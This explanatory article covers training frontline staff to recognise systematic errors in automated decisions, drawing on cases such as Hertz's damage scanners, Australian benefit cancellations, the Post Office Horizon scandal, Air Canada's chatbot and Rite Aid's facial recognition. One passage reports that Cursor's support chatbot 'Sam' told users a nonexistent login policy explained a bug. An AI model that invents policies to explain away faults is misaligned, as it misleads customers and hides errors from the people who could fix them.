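# Training frontline staff to recognise systematic errors in automated customer decisions

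## Isolated mistakes and systematic errors in automated decisions

Many organisations use software to decide whom to pay, refuse, flag or charge. An automated decision is an outcome for a customer that software produces or largely determines. The software may apply fixed rules, match records between two databases, or use a predictive model (a program that estimates something about a customer from past cases) or a language model like those behind chatbots. When a decision is wrong, the first people in the organisation to hear about it are often frontline staff, such as call handlers, caseworkers, and branch and shop employees. Training them to recognise systematic errors means teaching them to ask whether the same error is affecting other customers, and to report that suspicion to someone who can check it.

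In autumn 2024, the car rental company Hertz began installing AI scanners at US airports to check returned cars for damage. In a letter to the company's chief executive, US Senator Blumenthal (2025) described a renter who returned a car on which neither the renter nor a Hertz employee could see any damage. The scanner registered a dent, and Hertz charged the renter $195, of which $80 was for the repair and $115 was for detecting the damage and processing the claim. Blumenthal learned of the case from the press, and it is unclear from his account whether the dent was there, since people do miss small dents.

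Suppose, though, that the scanner was wrong. If the cause was a wet leaf stuck to the door, that would be an isolated mistake, a wrong outcome whose cause is confined to one case. But the new lights above the return lane might throw a reflection that the software classifies as a dent on any dark car. That would be a systematic error, a wrong outcome whose cause will produce the same kind of outcome for other customers in similar circumstances. Renters of dark cars would then be the affected group, the customers who share the circumstance that triggers the error. In both cases, the employee at the return desk sees one undamaged car and one charge.

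"Systematic" here means that the errors share a cause, however often they occur. A systematic error with a rare trigger may affect three people a year. Isolated mistakes can be frequent, as when a dozen tired clerks each mistype something different on the same afternoon. So the first case of a systematic error looks exactly like an isolated mistake. Counting similar cases helps to tell the two apart, but confirming which it is requires finding the cause.

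Employees may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output and discount evidence against it. An employee who looked at a car, saw no damage, and then concludes "I must have missed it" may be doing this. TechSpot described a renter with a $195 charge, perhaps the same one, who complained that customer service stood by the AI's finding. It is hard to tell from outside whether the agents showed automation bias, followed an instruction from above, or looked at the pictures and agreed with the scanner. Hertz told The Autopian, a motoring site, that live agents review all the damage images that a customer disputes through its chat service.

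### Where systematic errors come from

A person who makes a mistake can look again and notice it. Caetano and Simpson-Young point out in *5 ways to help prevent AI from deepening social inequality* that an AI system will repeat its error however many times it processes the same data under the same circumstances. Plain rule-based software will too, and it caused some of the best-documented cases of systematic error.

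In one of those cases, which involved no machine learning, a rule for Australian unemployment benefits stopped matching the law. Job seekers have to meet requirements such as attending appointments in return for payment, and repeated failures bring penalties. Until April 2022, if officials found that someone had persistently failed to meet these requirements without a reasonable excuse, the law required them to reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so officials had to consider whether cancelling was sensible when, for example, someone missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

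The software was not updated when an amendment gave officials discretion over cancelling payments. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), when an official recorded a failure without reasonable excuse, the system cancelled the payment immediately, with no step at which anyone could exercise that discretion. The error affected 964 people before the head of the responsible department paused the cancellations in July 2024. The department's policy staff had thought its lawyers understood how the automation worked, and the lawyers had thought the policy staff understood what the amendment implied. Quality checks at both of the agencies involved missed the error. Each cancellation would have looked correct to anyone who knew only the old rule. The employment department (DEWR)'s *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* sets out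 plans to remove the automation during 2026 wherever the law requires that.

Software can also apply the right rule to missing or misread facts. HMRC, the UK tax authority, stopped Child Benefit for some families based on incomplete travel records, using data matching rather than AI. Image recognition can fail in a similar way. Wilkins, writing for the technology site Futurism, relayed a Hertz customer's account of being charged $350 for two dime-sized bumps that the customer said could have been dirt. If they were dirt, anyone who returned a car after driving on a muddy road risked the same charge.

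Systematic errors can also come from thresholds, the cut-offs at which software acts, such as the fraud score above which it blocks a payment or the size of mark above which a rental company sends a bill. If a threshold is set in the wrong place, outcomes can be wrong even when every detection is accurate. Another Hertz customer in Wilkins's article faced a $440 charge, including $190 in fees, for an inch-long scuff on a wheel. The complaint was about the size of the bill, and the scuff itself seems to have been real. Hertz told The Autopian that its damage policy had not changed. The scanner's maker, UVeye, reportedly advertises that its technology detects five times as much damage as manual checks, a figure that Blumenthal quoted back to Hertz. Both statements can be true. A policy that customers tolerated when employees overlooked small scuffs will lead to bills for many more of them once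 a scanner misses very few. The OECD's *Hertz's AI Damage Scanner Triggers Controversy Over Excessive Customer Charges* (2025), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, is consistent with this reading, as its note on one press report finds no indication that the scanner malfunctioned.

Predictive models add a cause of systematic error that fixed rules do not have, because they learn from past cases. If few of those cases concern a particular minority, a model's predictions for that minority will tend to be worse. Caetano and Simpson-Young describe a hypothetical bank whose loan managers used to refuse some groups unfairly. A model trained on those decisions will underestimate those groups' ability to repay. The branch employee who passes on a refusal has little evidence of the error, since the score looks plausible and a customer who is refused the loan has no chance to show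 that they would have repaid it.

Updates create a different problem, because the system may no longer behave as staff have learned to expect. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that the consultancy Deloitte reviewed the Australian benefits software in 2025 and found it increasingly unstable. Deloitte confirmed that design flaws and the unanticipated consequences of successive changes to the system had harmed job seekers. This too was rule-based software. A firm that buys in an AI model runs a similar risk each time the supplier replaces the version, and its call handlers may learn of the change after everyone else.

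A language model can give the same false statement to many customers. New York City launched a chatbot in 2023 to help business owners with city rules. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes earlier tests in which the chatbot wrongly said that businesses could refuse cash and take a cut of employees' tips. It did not repeat its errors as regularly as a fixed rule would. In The Markup's original report of March 2024, reprinted by HackerNoon, one reporter got the correct answer on whether landlords have to accept housing vouchers, but ten colleagues who asked the same question all got the wrong one. An employee who tests a question once and gets a correct reply therefore learns very little about what customers are being told. Auditors for the New York City Comptroller (2026) concluded that the chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information, and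 the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

A false statement can also hide another fault. In April 2025, users of the coding tool Cursor found that switching devices logged them out. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that a support email signed "Sam" called this expected behaviour under a new login policy. Sam was a chatbot and the policy did not exist. The company was soon investigating a bug, but a customer who believed the email had no reason to report the logouts again.

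### A fault that barely moves the total

An invented but realistic example shows how such a fault can stay hidden. A firm makes 20,000 automated decisions a month. Normally 0.5% of them are wrong, which is the firm's baseline rate, so it makes 100 errors a month from unrelated causes. One group of customers accounts for 2% of the decisions, or 400, and about 2 of those are wrong. Then a fault raises that group's error rate to 10%.

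| | Decisions a month | Errors before | Errors after | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected group | 400 | 2 | 40 | 0.5% | 10% |
| All other customers | 19,600 | 98 | 98 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Total | 20,000 | 100 | 138 | 0.5% | 0.69% |

The chance of a wrong decision has risen twentyfold for customers in the group, but the firm's overall accuracy has fallen only from 99.5% to 99.31%, so a dashboard with an alarm set at 1% will not flag the change.

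Firms know only about the errors that customers complain about or checkers find. If the firm knew about every error, a monthly count of 138 would stand out, since chance typically moves a count of 100 by about 10 in either direction. But a quality team that examines 500 decisions at random each month would expect to find 2.5 errors in a normal month and about 3.5 with the fault running, and nobody could tell those two months apart. Only about 10 of the 500 decisions would concern the affected group. Splitting the figures by group would expose the fault quickly, but only if someone already had an idea which group to check.

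Nine in ten customers in the group still get a correct decision, so one colleague's report that their case went through fine is weak evidence that there is no fault. Only about 38 of the 138 wrong decisions come from the fault, so an employee who attributed every wrong decision to a systematic error would be wrong most of the time.

### Human-centred AI and what staff know

The research literature gives "human-centred AI" a fairly definite meaning, usually traced to the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, though the phrase is also used loosely. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) treats human control and automation as separate dimensions, so a design can have plenty of both. A phone camera, for example, sets its own focus and exposure, but the photographer can still tap the screen to focus on something else. Shneiderman was arguing against a 1978 scale that ran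 in ten steps from full human control to full computer control, so that each gain in automation reduced human control. A recent review, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), uses Shneiderman's framework to sort failures into over-automation, where people have too little control, and over-control, where they have too much.

Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. Its designers believed it could not fail, so they left it out of the manual, and pilots had no training in switching to manual override. For organisations, Shneiderman recommends audit trails that let people review failures and near misses, open invitations to report problems, internal boards that examine what went wrong, and actions that users can reverse. In a call centre, an employee would then be able to find out what the software did to a customer,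 hold or undo that action, and report it to someone responsible for investigating.

That last step is an extrapolation. Shneiderman's examples are mostly devices such as thermostats, lifts and pain-relief pumps, which are operated by the person they serve. In customer service, the employee operates the system but the customer bears the outcome, and often neither has any say over the software. The framework is also a design argument rather than an experimental result, and Shneiderman lists objective measures of human control as work still to do. The framework does help to separate control from mere presence. An official took part in every one of the Australian cancellations and judged the job seeker's excuse, but had no say in what the system did next. The Hertz employee inspected the car, but the charge still went out.

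The main advantage frontline staff have over a dashboard is information that nobody entered into the system. A dashboard adds up recorded outcomes, but the employee has seen the car, or has heard the customer explain that they did attend, only later in the day. Staff also notice when two customers who don't know each other tell the same odd story in one week, or when the official explanation makes no sense to the customer. Very little of this reaches the organisation unless someone writes it down. Blumenthal asked Hertz how many damage claims involved cars on which an employee's own inspection had found nothing. That figure is close to ideal for spotting a scanner fault, but Hertz could supply it only if employees had recorded the cars on which they saw no damage.

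Staff can also miss errors because they don't meet the customers who pay or give up without complaining, and because they judge decisions against the rules as they know them. The Australian officials saw job seekers' reasons in case after case for more than two years, but they were working from outdated procedures.

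## Why staff and employers blame the computer

A customer at a bank counter asks why the bank refused a loan, and the employee replies, "The computer won't let me." The employee is blaming the computer, which means presenting an automated outcome as nobody's decision, so that no person examines it or answers for it. An employee might say this because they trust the refusal, because they think it is wrong and can do nothing about it, or because they would rather not discuss it. A manager who overhears the reply could therefore be right or wrong to conclude that the employee needs training.

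One way to find out is to pick a decision the organisation already knows was wrong and go through the file with the employee in private, with plenty of time. Listening to a few of the employee's calls also helps, since someone who judges the file well may still fob customers off.

| What lies behind the words | What a manager would notice | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The employee believes the output | They defend the wrong decision even with the contrary evidence in front of them | Training, with practice on decisions that were wrong |
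| The employee doubts the output but cannot act | They spot the error in private, but their case notes show no challenge to it | Time, access to the reasons for a decision, and the power to pause it |
| The employee or the employer wants to avoid answering | Customers get the same explanation whatever evidence they bring, and nobody can name the person responsible for the outcome | A named person who has to answer, and no scripts or targets that reward ending the conversation |

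These signs are rules of thumb, and the causes can overlap. An employee whose objections have had no effect for a year may stop looking for errors, and will then behave much like someone who believes the output. Training would help that employee spot errors for a while, but it would not give them anywhere to report those errors.

### Believing the output

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that the bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. One experiment it cites, which had 2,784 participants, has details that matter for staff training.

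For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited people in the US through an online platform and showed each person ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A figure "according to the AI" appeared above each table, and participants had to judge whether it was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves to control which ones were wrong. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion. Half of the participants could reject a suggestion with a click, while the other half also had to enter the correct value.

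The participants who had to enter a value rejected fewer suggestions and let more wrong ones through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this result but omits that they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher (68% against 66%). So a small extra burden made people object less often, whether or not they had good grounds. An organisation that wants to hear about systematic errors is probably worse off as a result, even if accuracy holds up, because a false alarm usually takes up a few minutes of someone's time, while an error that staff accept may go on for years.

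Some of what looks like trust in the computer is reluctance to do more work. If a call handler has to fill in a two-page form to challenge a decision, a course on automation bias is unlikely to produce many challenges. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether the computer's suggestion is wrong and another work out the right answer. A call centre could similarly let staff flag a doubtful decision with one click and leave the proof to someone else.

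The best argument for training in this experiment comes from the kinds of error people caught. Participants spotted 82% of the figures with a slip such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a valid figure, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. These percentages are rough because they come from a handful of tables. But the pattern fits the Australian benefit cancellations, and being vigilant does little to help people who don't know what the right answer would look like.

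About 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, and those with a more favourable view of it missed more errors. The sceptics were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers measured these attitudes but did not change them, so the result doesn't show that training should make staff suspicious. They did try to change people's impressions by making the first three suggestions all right or all wrong, but this had no clear effect on later answers. A small cash bonus for the most accurate participants also had no clear effect.

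It is uncertain how much of this applies to experienced staff. Beck and colleagues tested online workers on an unfamiliar task, and they ask whether loan officers would behave the same way if rejecting an AI recommendation meant extra paperwork. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not find it all used subject experts on tasks that suited their expertise, whereas five of the nine that did used online workers with no stake in the result. A manager of long-serving caseworkers should therefore be slow to assume that the problem is their belief in the computer.

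Training staff only to resist the software could also lead them to resist it when it is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public. Both groups made an identification themselves and then saw an AI recommendation. The public switched to a wrong recommendation at a rate of 9.0%, and the cadets at 3.9%. But when their own identification was wrong, the cadets were no more likely than the public to accept a correct recommendation. The cadets' training may not explain the difference in error rates, because people who choose a military academy differ from the public in other ways. It is worth measuring both how often trained staff reject the software's wrong decisions and how often they accept its right ones.

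### Doubting the output without being able to act

Some employees can see that an outcome is bad for the customer in front of them. *Frontstage Mediation Work* (Sohn, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 drivers for Shucle, a South Korean service in which several passengers share a vehicle. Software decides whom to pick up, in what order and by what route, and the driver carries out these decisions in front of the passengers. The interviews covered what happens when passengers dislike the result.

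The drivers described doing a lot of work that isn't in any job description. They watched passengers' faces in the mirror when a detour came up on the screen. They apologised for delays they had not caused, and one said, "I apologize like I'm the one who's late." They improvised explanations because they had little training in how the software worked and little access to the reasons for its decisions. Some deviated from the instructions by taking shortcuts or letting people out near a stop rather than at it, and one admitted to speeding to make up lost time. Passengers rate each ride, and the ratings count towards the driver's evaluation, so drivers had a reason to keep passengers calm.

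None of these decisions were errors. Shared rides are supposed to make detours to collect other passengers, so the study offers no direct evidence on whether drivers notice faults. But it describes habits that would hide one. For example, drivers told passengers that the route was the most efficient one overall. If a mapping fault began sending every vehicle the long way round a bridge that had reopened, drivers could give the same explanation, and passengers might accept it. The system's logs could show that a driver had left the route, but not why, and the company might treat this as disobedience. Sohn and colleagues call their account preliminary because it comes from a single service, but they expect staff to do similar work wherever they have to deliver automated decisions in person, including loan refusals.

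These drivers lack information and authority, and teaching them to recognise bad decisions would not supply either. Employees may also keep quiet because they fear trouble or expect nothing to change. A manager can look for signs of this by comparing what staff say over lunch with what they write in the case notes.

Sohn and colleagues also mention earlier research on shop cashiers, who sometimes blame the self-checkout machine to repair relations with an annoyed customer. This is understandable, since the cashier didn't choose the machine but has to deal with the customer's annoyance. It becomes a problem when an organisation comes to rely on blaming the machine.

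### The computer as scapegoat and the worker as crumple zone

In *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the classic argument against blaming the computer. She starts from the idea that a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault in doing so. An accountable person steps forward to answer for such a harm. Computers now carry out many tasks that people in positions of responsibility used to do. When such a task goes wrong, the computer is a cause of the harm, and often the most obvious one, so people tend to stop looking for others. But a computer cannot be at fault, any more than the bullet can in a shooting. People therefore blame something that cannot answer for the harm and overlook those who could.

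Nissenbaum counted this as one of four barriers to accountability. Another is that so many people contribute to a system that none of them seems responsible, much as the lawyers and policy staff in the Australian case each relied on the other. The remaining two are treating bugs as inevitable and owning software while disclaiming liability for it.

Under Nissenbaum's argument, staff can still say that the software is the cause. "The system is cancelling these payments before anyone has decided to" is a useful fault report, and a good manager would want to hear it. She objects to ending the explanation there, because people wrote and approved the rule, and someone could switch it off.

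Machine learning makes it more respectable to blame the computer and look no further. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, gives the example of a system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. If its errors stay within the expected 6%, its makers can treat each missed tumour as a property of the system, although people chose to accept that error rate. Similarly, a firm with a baseline error rate of 0.5% can tell every customer who receives a wrong decision that no system is perfect. This is true, but the firm would give the same answer if all those errors had a single cause.

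*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite case, in which a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators did make mistakes, including shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and managers had tolerated filter problems for weeks. Early headlines still blamed human error.

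Nissenbaum is concerned with people who escape blame by pointing at a machine, and Elish with cases where the operator is blamed instead of the machine. Both mistakes spare the people who designed the system, bought it or set its thresholds from having to explain themselves. One wrong refusal can produce both. An employee might tell the customer on the phone that the computer decided, and months later, when the case reaches a newspaper, the firm might say that its staff were always free to question the computer.

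This is a reason to be wary of training that only tells staff they are responsible for catching errors. If they can't see why the software refused someone, or have only 90 seconds to decide, the course has mainly prepared them to take the blame. A legal duty of human oversight can have the same effect when the person overseeing has no real power. Elish does not think the nearest worker always gets blamed, though. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and press reports blamed the computer rather than the technicians. By then, months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A firm that investigates the cause before commenting publicly is probably less likely to blame the wrong person.

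### The Post Office helpline

The UK Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. It was conventional software with no machine learning. Many branches are run by subpostmasters, who are contractors rather than employees. The Post Office held them liable for losses and in most cases expected them to pay any shortfall Horizon showed. Subpostmasters who could not make sense of the figures could ring a helpline.

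About 555 claimants later sued the Post Office, alleging, among other things, that it had misinformed people who called the helpline about problems with Horizon. Many former subpostmasters recall being told that nobody else was having the same trouble. Mrs Stubbs, who gave evidence, had rung the helpline many times and kept her own paper records. In *Post Office Group Litigation*, the judge called her a careful and honest witness. He found that the Post Office had not investigated her losses in any normal sense and had simply insisted that she pay.

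The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, had discovered before the launch that Horizon could show losses that were not real. It also found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known this. Yet throughout the life of the first version, the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate." Subpostmasters had begun complaining almost as soon as the system arrived. According to Computer Weekly, Anthony Oppenheim, a former finance director at the company that built Horizon, told the inquiry that the early problems should have stopped the launch and that subpostmasters who struggled to balance their books should have been given the benefit of the doubt.

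In December 2019 the High Court ruled on whether Horizon worked properly. According to the inquiry, the judge accepted the claimants' main contentions without reservation. An appendix to the judgment, *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists faults in the system and the years in which people experienced them. With even a rough version of that list, a helpline worker could have told some callers that the loss might not be real.

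Williams estimates that courts across the UK convicted about 1,000 people on the basis of Horizon evidence, and that about 10,000 people are eligible for redress. His 2025 report, the first volume, covers the human impact and compensation. He left the detailed evidence about who knew what to later volumes. In July 2026, Volume 1 was still the main item on the website of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry.

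Telling a caller that "nobody else has this problem" implies that the error is an isolated mistake. A helpline worker could honestly say this only after checking other people's calls and asking the engineers. It isn't clear how many workers believed what they said, though some may well have, since it was their employer's official position. Training them to spot patterns would have achieved little while the Post Office insisted there were none. A worker who knew nothing about other cases could at least have said so, leaving the question open.

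Horizon is also a severe example of Elish's crumple zone, because the Post Office assumed the software was faultless and treated the person at the till as a thief. The inquiry describes how subpostmasters could in turn discipline their own branch assistants when Horizon's figures didn't add up. These subpostmasters presumably trusted the same system that would lead the Post Office to suspect subpostmasters.

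The helpline's answer would be even harder to challenge if the software were a predictive model. Mrs Stubbs could compare Horizon's figures with her own paper records, but a customer with a low credit score has no records that show what the score should have been.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

Employers can also blame the computer in front of a tribunal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022, after a grandmother's death. According to the chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But according to a page it linked to, the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid full price and applied within days, but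 did not get the refund.

Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot in February 2023. An Air Canada representative replied that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. So at least one employee did good frontline work by recognising the error and seeing that it might affect other customers, but Moffatt still did not get the money.

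Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this a remarkable submission and wrote that it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The airline did not use that often-repeated phrase itself. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

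Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so it is unclear whether the chatbot used a language model, but Rivers's reasoning would be the same either way. The case is close to a pure example of Nissenbaum's scapegoat. A training course for call handlers would probably not have helped, because someone with authority over refunds needed to accept that the chatbot's answer was the airline's.

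### The same refusal, explained badly and well

Suppose a phone company refuses a contract to a customer who has just moved into a new block of flats. The company's software could not find the address in its database. The customer has brought a council tax bill with the address on it, but the shop employee cannot override the refusal.

A bad explanation would be, "I'm sorry, the system has declined you. It doesn't tell us why, and there's nothing anyone can do. You could try again in six months." This may be polite, and the employee may believe it, but it doesn't help the customer challenge the decision or teach the company anything about its database.

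It would be better to say, "We refused this because our address check couldn't find your flat. Your council tax bill looks fine to me, so I think we may have got this wrong. I can't reverse it myself, but Priya in the credit team can. I'm sending her a copy now, and she'll ring you by Thursday. I don't know whether your neighbours have had the same problem, so I'll ask her to check that too."

The better explanation takes perhaps twenty seconds longer. The employee can give it only if the reason for the refusal is on the screen and Priya has time to ring.

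## Giving staff the information, authority and time to question a decision

A phone company could train that shop employee for a week and still hear the bad explanation if the screen shows only "declined". To question a refusal, staff need to see the inputs the software used and the reason for the outcome. They also need a searchable list of known faults and a current error profile, a plain description of where the system goes wrong, for whom and how often. Finally, they need the power to override or suspend a decision, and time to investigate it without hurting their performance against targets. An organisation should put these in place before it pays for a course.

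### Inputs and reasons

Suppose the screen shows the address the software searched for, and the employee compares it with the customer's council tax bill. If someone typed "Mill Horse" instead of "Mill House", the mistake is isolated and retyping the address fixes it. If the address is right but the building is missing from the database, every household in the block is likely to have the same problem.

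Staff who cannot see the inputs to a decision may resubmit the application in the hope of a different result. This sometimes works, but then nobody finds out what was wrong. Resubmitting can also leave a second credit check on the customer's file.

The reason staff are given for a decision has to be specific enough to check. An employee can check "address not found" against a document, but not "did not meet our criteria". Without such a reason, staff tend to make one up, as the South Korean drivers did when passengers asked about detours. A customer who is told the problem is "probably your credit history" might spend months paying off a card when the fault was in an address database.

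A predictive model's decision may have no single reason behind it, but software can often list the factors that lowered a score most. These lists are approximate, but the employee can at least ask whether each factor is true of this customer. One obstacle is that developers and staff want different things. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, surveyed 202 workers and 197 developers about AI for particular work tasks. Two of the largest differences were that developers leaned towards fast systems over explainable ones and basic systems over precise ones.

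General documentation helps staff only up to a point. Some Dutch cities publish registers of the algorithms they use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines one city's entry for Avola, a rule-based tool without machine learning that caseworkers use when deciding who gets welfare benefits. The entry covers the datasets, the legal articles behind the rules, the caseworker's discretion and the complaints procedure, which would make it a decent introduction for a new caseworker. But the study's eight participants, who included city staff and ombudsmen, helped to identify hazards that the register alone would not have revealed, such as the system's performance getting worse over time. A register entry also can't explain to a caseworker why the software rejected a particular applicant.

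### Error profiles and lists of known faults

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, use "error profile" to mean the distribution of error rates across groups. They want regulators to treat an uneven profile as a reason to demand more information. Shop staff need a plainer version, which might read: "Address check. Wrongly fails about 1 customer in 200 overall, but about 1 in 8 in buildings less than a year old. Last measured 3 November." An employee who reads this knows that a customer from a new building who fails the check deserves a second look, and that most others who fail it probably don't.

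Without a profile, staff rely on hearsay from colleagues or assume that the software is equally reliable for everyone. An out-of-date profile can be worse than none, because after a software update it leads staff to look for errors in the wrong place. The date on the entry is therefore as important as the numbers.

A firm that buys its software may find that the supplier treats error rates as confidential. Cofone and Strandburg argue that organisations can disclose these rates without giving away trade secrets or helping people to game the system. This seems right for wrongful refusals. It is less obvious for missed fraud, because a list of the frauds a check misses would help fraudsters, but call handlers rarely need that information.

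A list of known faults describes particular faults that someone has already reported, whereas the error profile gives rates, which may have no known explanation. Each entry should record which customers the fault affects, when it began, what staff should do and whether anyone has fixed it. It should describe the symptom in the words a customer would use, because a call handler who hears "it says my flat doesn't exist" will not find an entry filed under "gazetteer synchronisation failure".

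Without a shared list of reported faults, every employee investigates the same fault from scratch, or tells the caller that nobody else has the problem, as the Post Office helpline reportedly did. But staff who have a list may take an empty search result as proof that the system is working. The results page could display "nobody has reported this yet" with a button for reporting the fault.

### The power to pause, and time to use it

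An override is a staff member's power to suspend or reverse an automated decision in one case. Letting many staff suspend decisions is usually safer than letting them reverse decisions, because persuasive fraudsters will ask for reversals and a few employees will do favours for friends. If a rental company's scanner charges a customer for a dent that the employee cannot see, putting the charge on hold for five days costs the company almost nothing. A firm can make reversals less risky by capping the amount an employee can reverse, requiring a written reason or asking a second employee to agree.

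Suspending a refusal does not help much, though, since the customer still has no phone. The employee needs something to offer while the credit team looks at the address, such as a prepaid SIM card.

Staff who can't override a decision often work around it. If an address check wrongly rejects a customer's new address, a shop employee might enter the old one, which the database recognises. This solves the customer's immediate problem, but leaves the company with a false record and no sign that its address check is broken. A logged override would also have helped the customer, and would have left evidence of the fault that could help the next one.

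Time is the easiest item to leave out because no one has to refuse it openly. Suppose a conscientious call handler answers 50 calls a day and exactly meets a target of six minutes each. Spending ten extra minutes on each of two doubtful decisions a day raises the average to 6.4 minutes, so the handler now misses the target every day. Beck and colleagues found that having to type in a corrected figure made people object less, so a penalty on someone's monthly review could well have a larger effect. Staff under this pressure accept the output or transfer the customer to another queue. The firm could remove the penalty by recording time spent checking decisions under a separate code and excluding it from the average. Some staff will use the code for breaks, so a supervisor can check a sample of the notes.

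### Rite Aid

Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in its shops to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. Software compared shoppers' faces with a database of at least tens of thousands of people and sent an alert to employees' phones when it found a match. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sued the company in December 2023.

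The FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid's facial recognition software produced thousands of false matches. An alert generally showed the stored photo, the new photo and an instruction, most commonly to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. The software also calculated a confidence score for each match, but employees generally did not see it. Company policy was to give them one or two hours of training, though Rite Aid rarely checked that they had received it. The training materials covered topics such as navigating the app and adding new faces. They mentioned false matches briefly or not at all, and nobody taught staff how to compare two faces.

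Employees did have some discretion, since they were supposed to act only if they believed the match. But this did not always help, and authority is dangerous when staff don't know how often the system is wrong. When their instructions were only to observe someone or offer customer service, employees recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them. In one incident, staff called the police on a Black woman after an alert matched her to a photo that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". In another, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

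The complaint also describes a clear systematic error. In May 2020, staff in the Bronx added a photo that triggered over 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5% of all the chain's alerts in that period. More than 99% of these alerts came from shops in or near Los Angeles, on the other side of the country. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of them, and it was always "Bad Match". Anyone who had sorted the alerts by photo would have found the fault, but the photo stayed in the database.

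One photo in Rite Aid's system set off over 900 alerts in five days across more than 130 shops. Each shop received an average of only one or two a day, so its staff had little chance of noticing the pattern. Rite Aid's policy required employees to record whether each alert was correct, but they left about two thirds blank, and the company did not enforce the rule. Staff would have had little reason to fill in the records if the photos they marked as bad kept coming back.

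Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans it from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. If it uses any other biometric surveillance system, or returns to facial recognition after the ban, it must train operators at least once a year. The training must cover how to judge whether an output is wrong, the system's known limitations, and biases such as automation bias. The company must record whether it judged each output inaccurate and what staff did about it. Every month it must look for and remove stored samples that have caused two or more wrong outputs. It must stop using a system if it lacks good scientific evidence that the outputs are likely to be accurate.

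These terms amount to an error profile and a crude list of known faults, but they cover the operator's working day in much less detail. The company has the duty to stop a faulty system, and the training provisions do not set aside time for checking a match. Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, so the programme's effectiveness there cannot be tested.

### Foodstuffs North Island

The New Zealand supermarket co-operative Foodstuffs North Island made a more careful attempt when it trialled facial recognition in 25 shops between February and September 2024 to recognise people who had already been violent or caused other serious harm there. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025), the trial complied with the Privacy Act because its safeguards reduced a high level of intrusion to an acceptable one.

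As one safeguard, two trained employees had to verify each match. The co-operative also raised the similarity score that triggered an alert from 90% to 92.5% during the trial. The Office's announcement, *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*, describes this as a way of managing the "computer says yes" risk (automation bias).

The trial's figures show why an error profile needs the right denominator. The cameras scanned about 226 million faces, counting repeat visits, and produced 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208. The remaining 534 amount to one for every 423,000 scans, which sounds negligible. But they are also 31% of the alerts, and this is the figure an employee needs when an alert arrives. (Some of the 534 may have been correct matches that staff could not confirm.)

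People also disagreed about what to count as an error. Foodstuffs reported one misidentification and four cases where staff worked out who the customer was after speaking to them. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* counts all five as mistaken identity, which seems fair because staff had approached the wrong person each time.

One of those people was a Māori mother whom staff at a Rotorua supermarket mistook for a thief banned from the shop. She said she felt racially discriminated against. The shop told Te Ao Māori News that it was a "genuine case of human error" (*Facial recognition*, 2024). The co-operative's own summary of the evaluation, *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*, reports a higher number of wrongful approaches, nine, and attributes them all to a failure in the human process.

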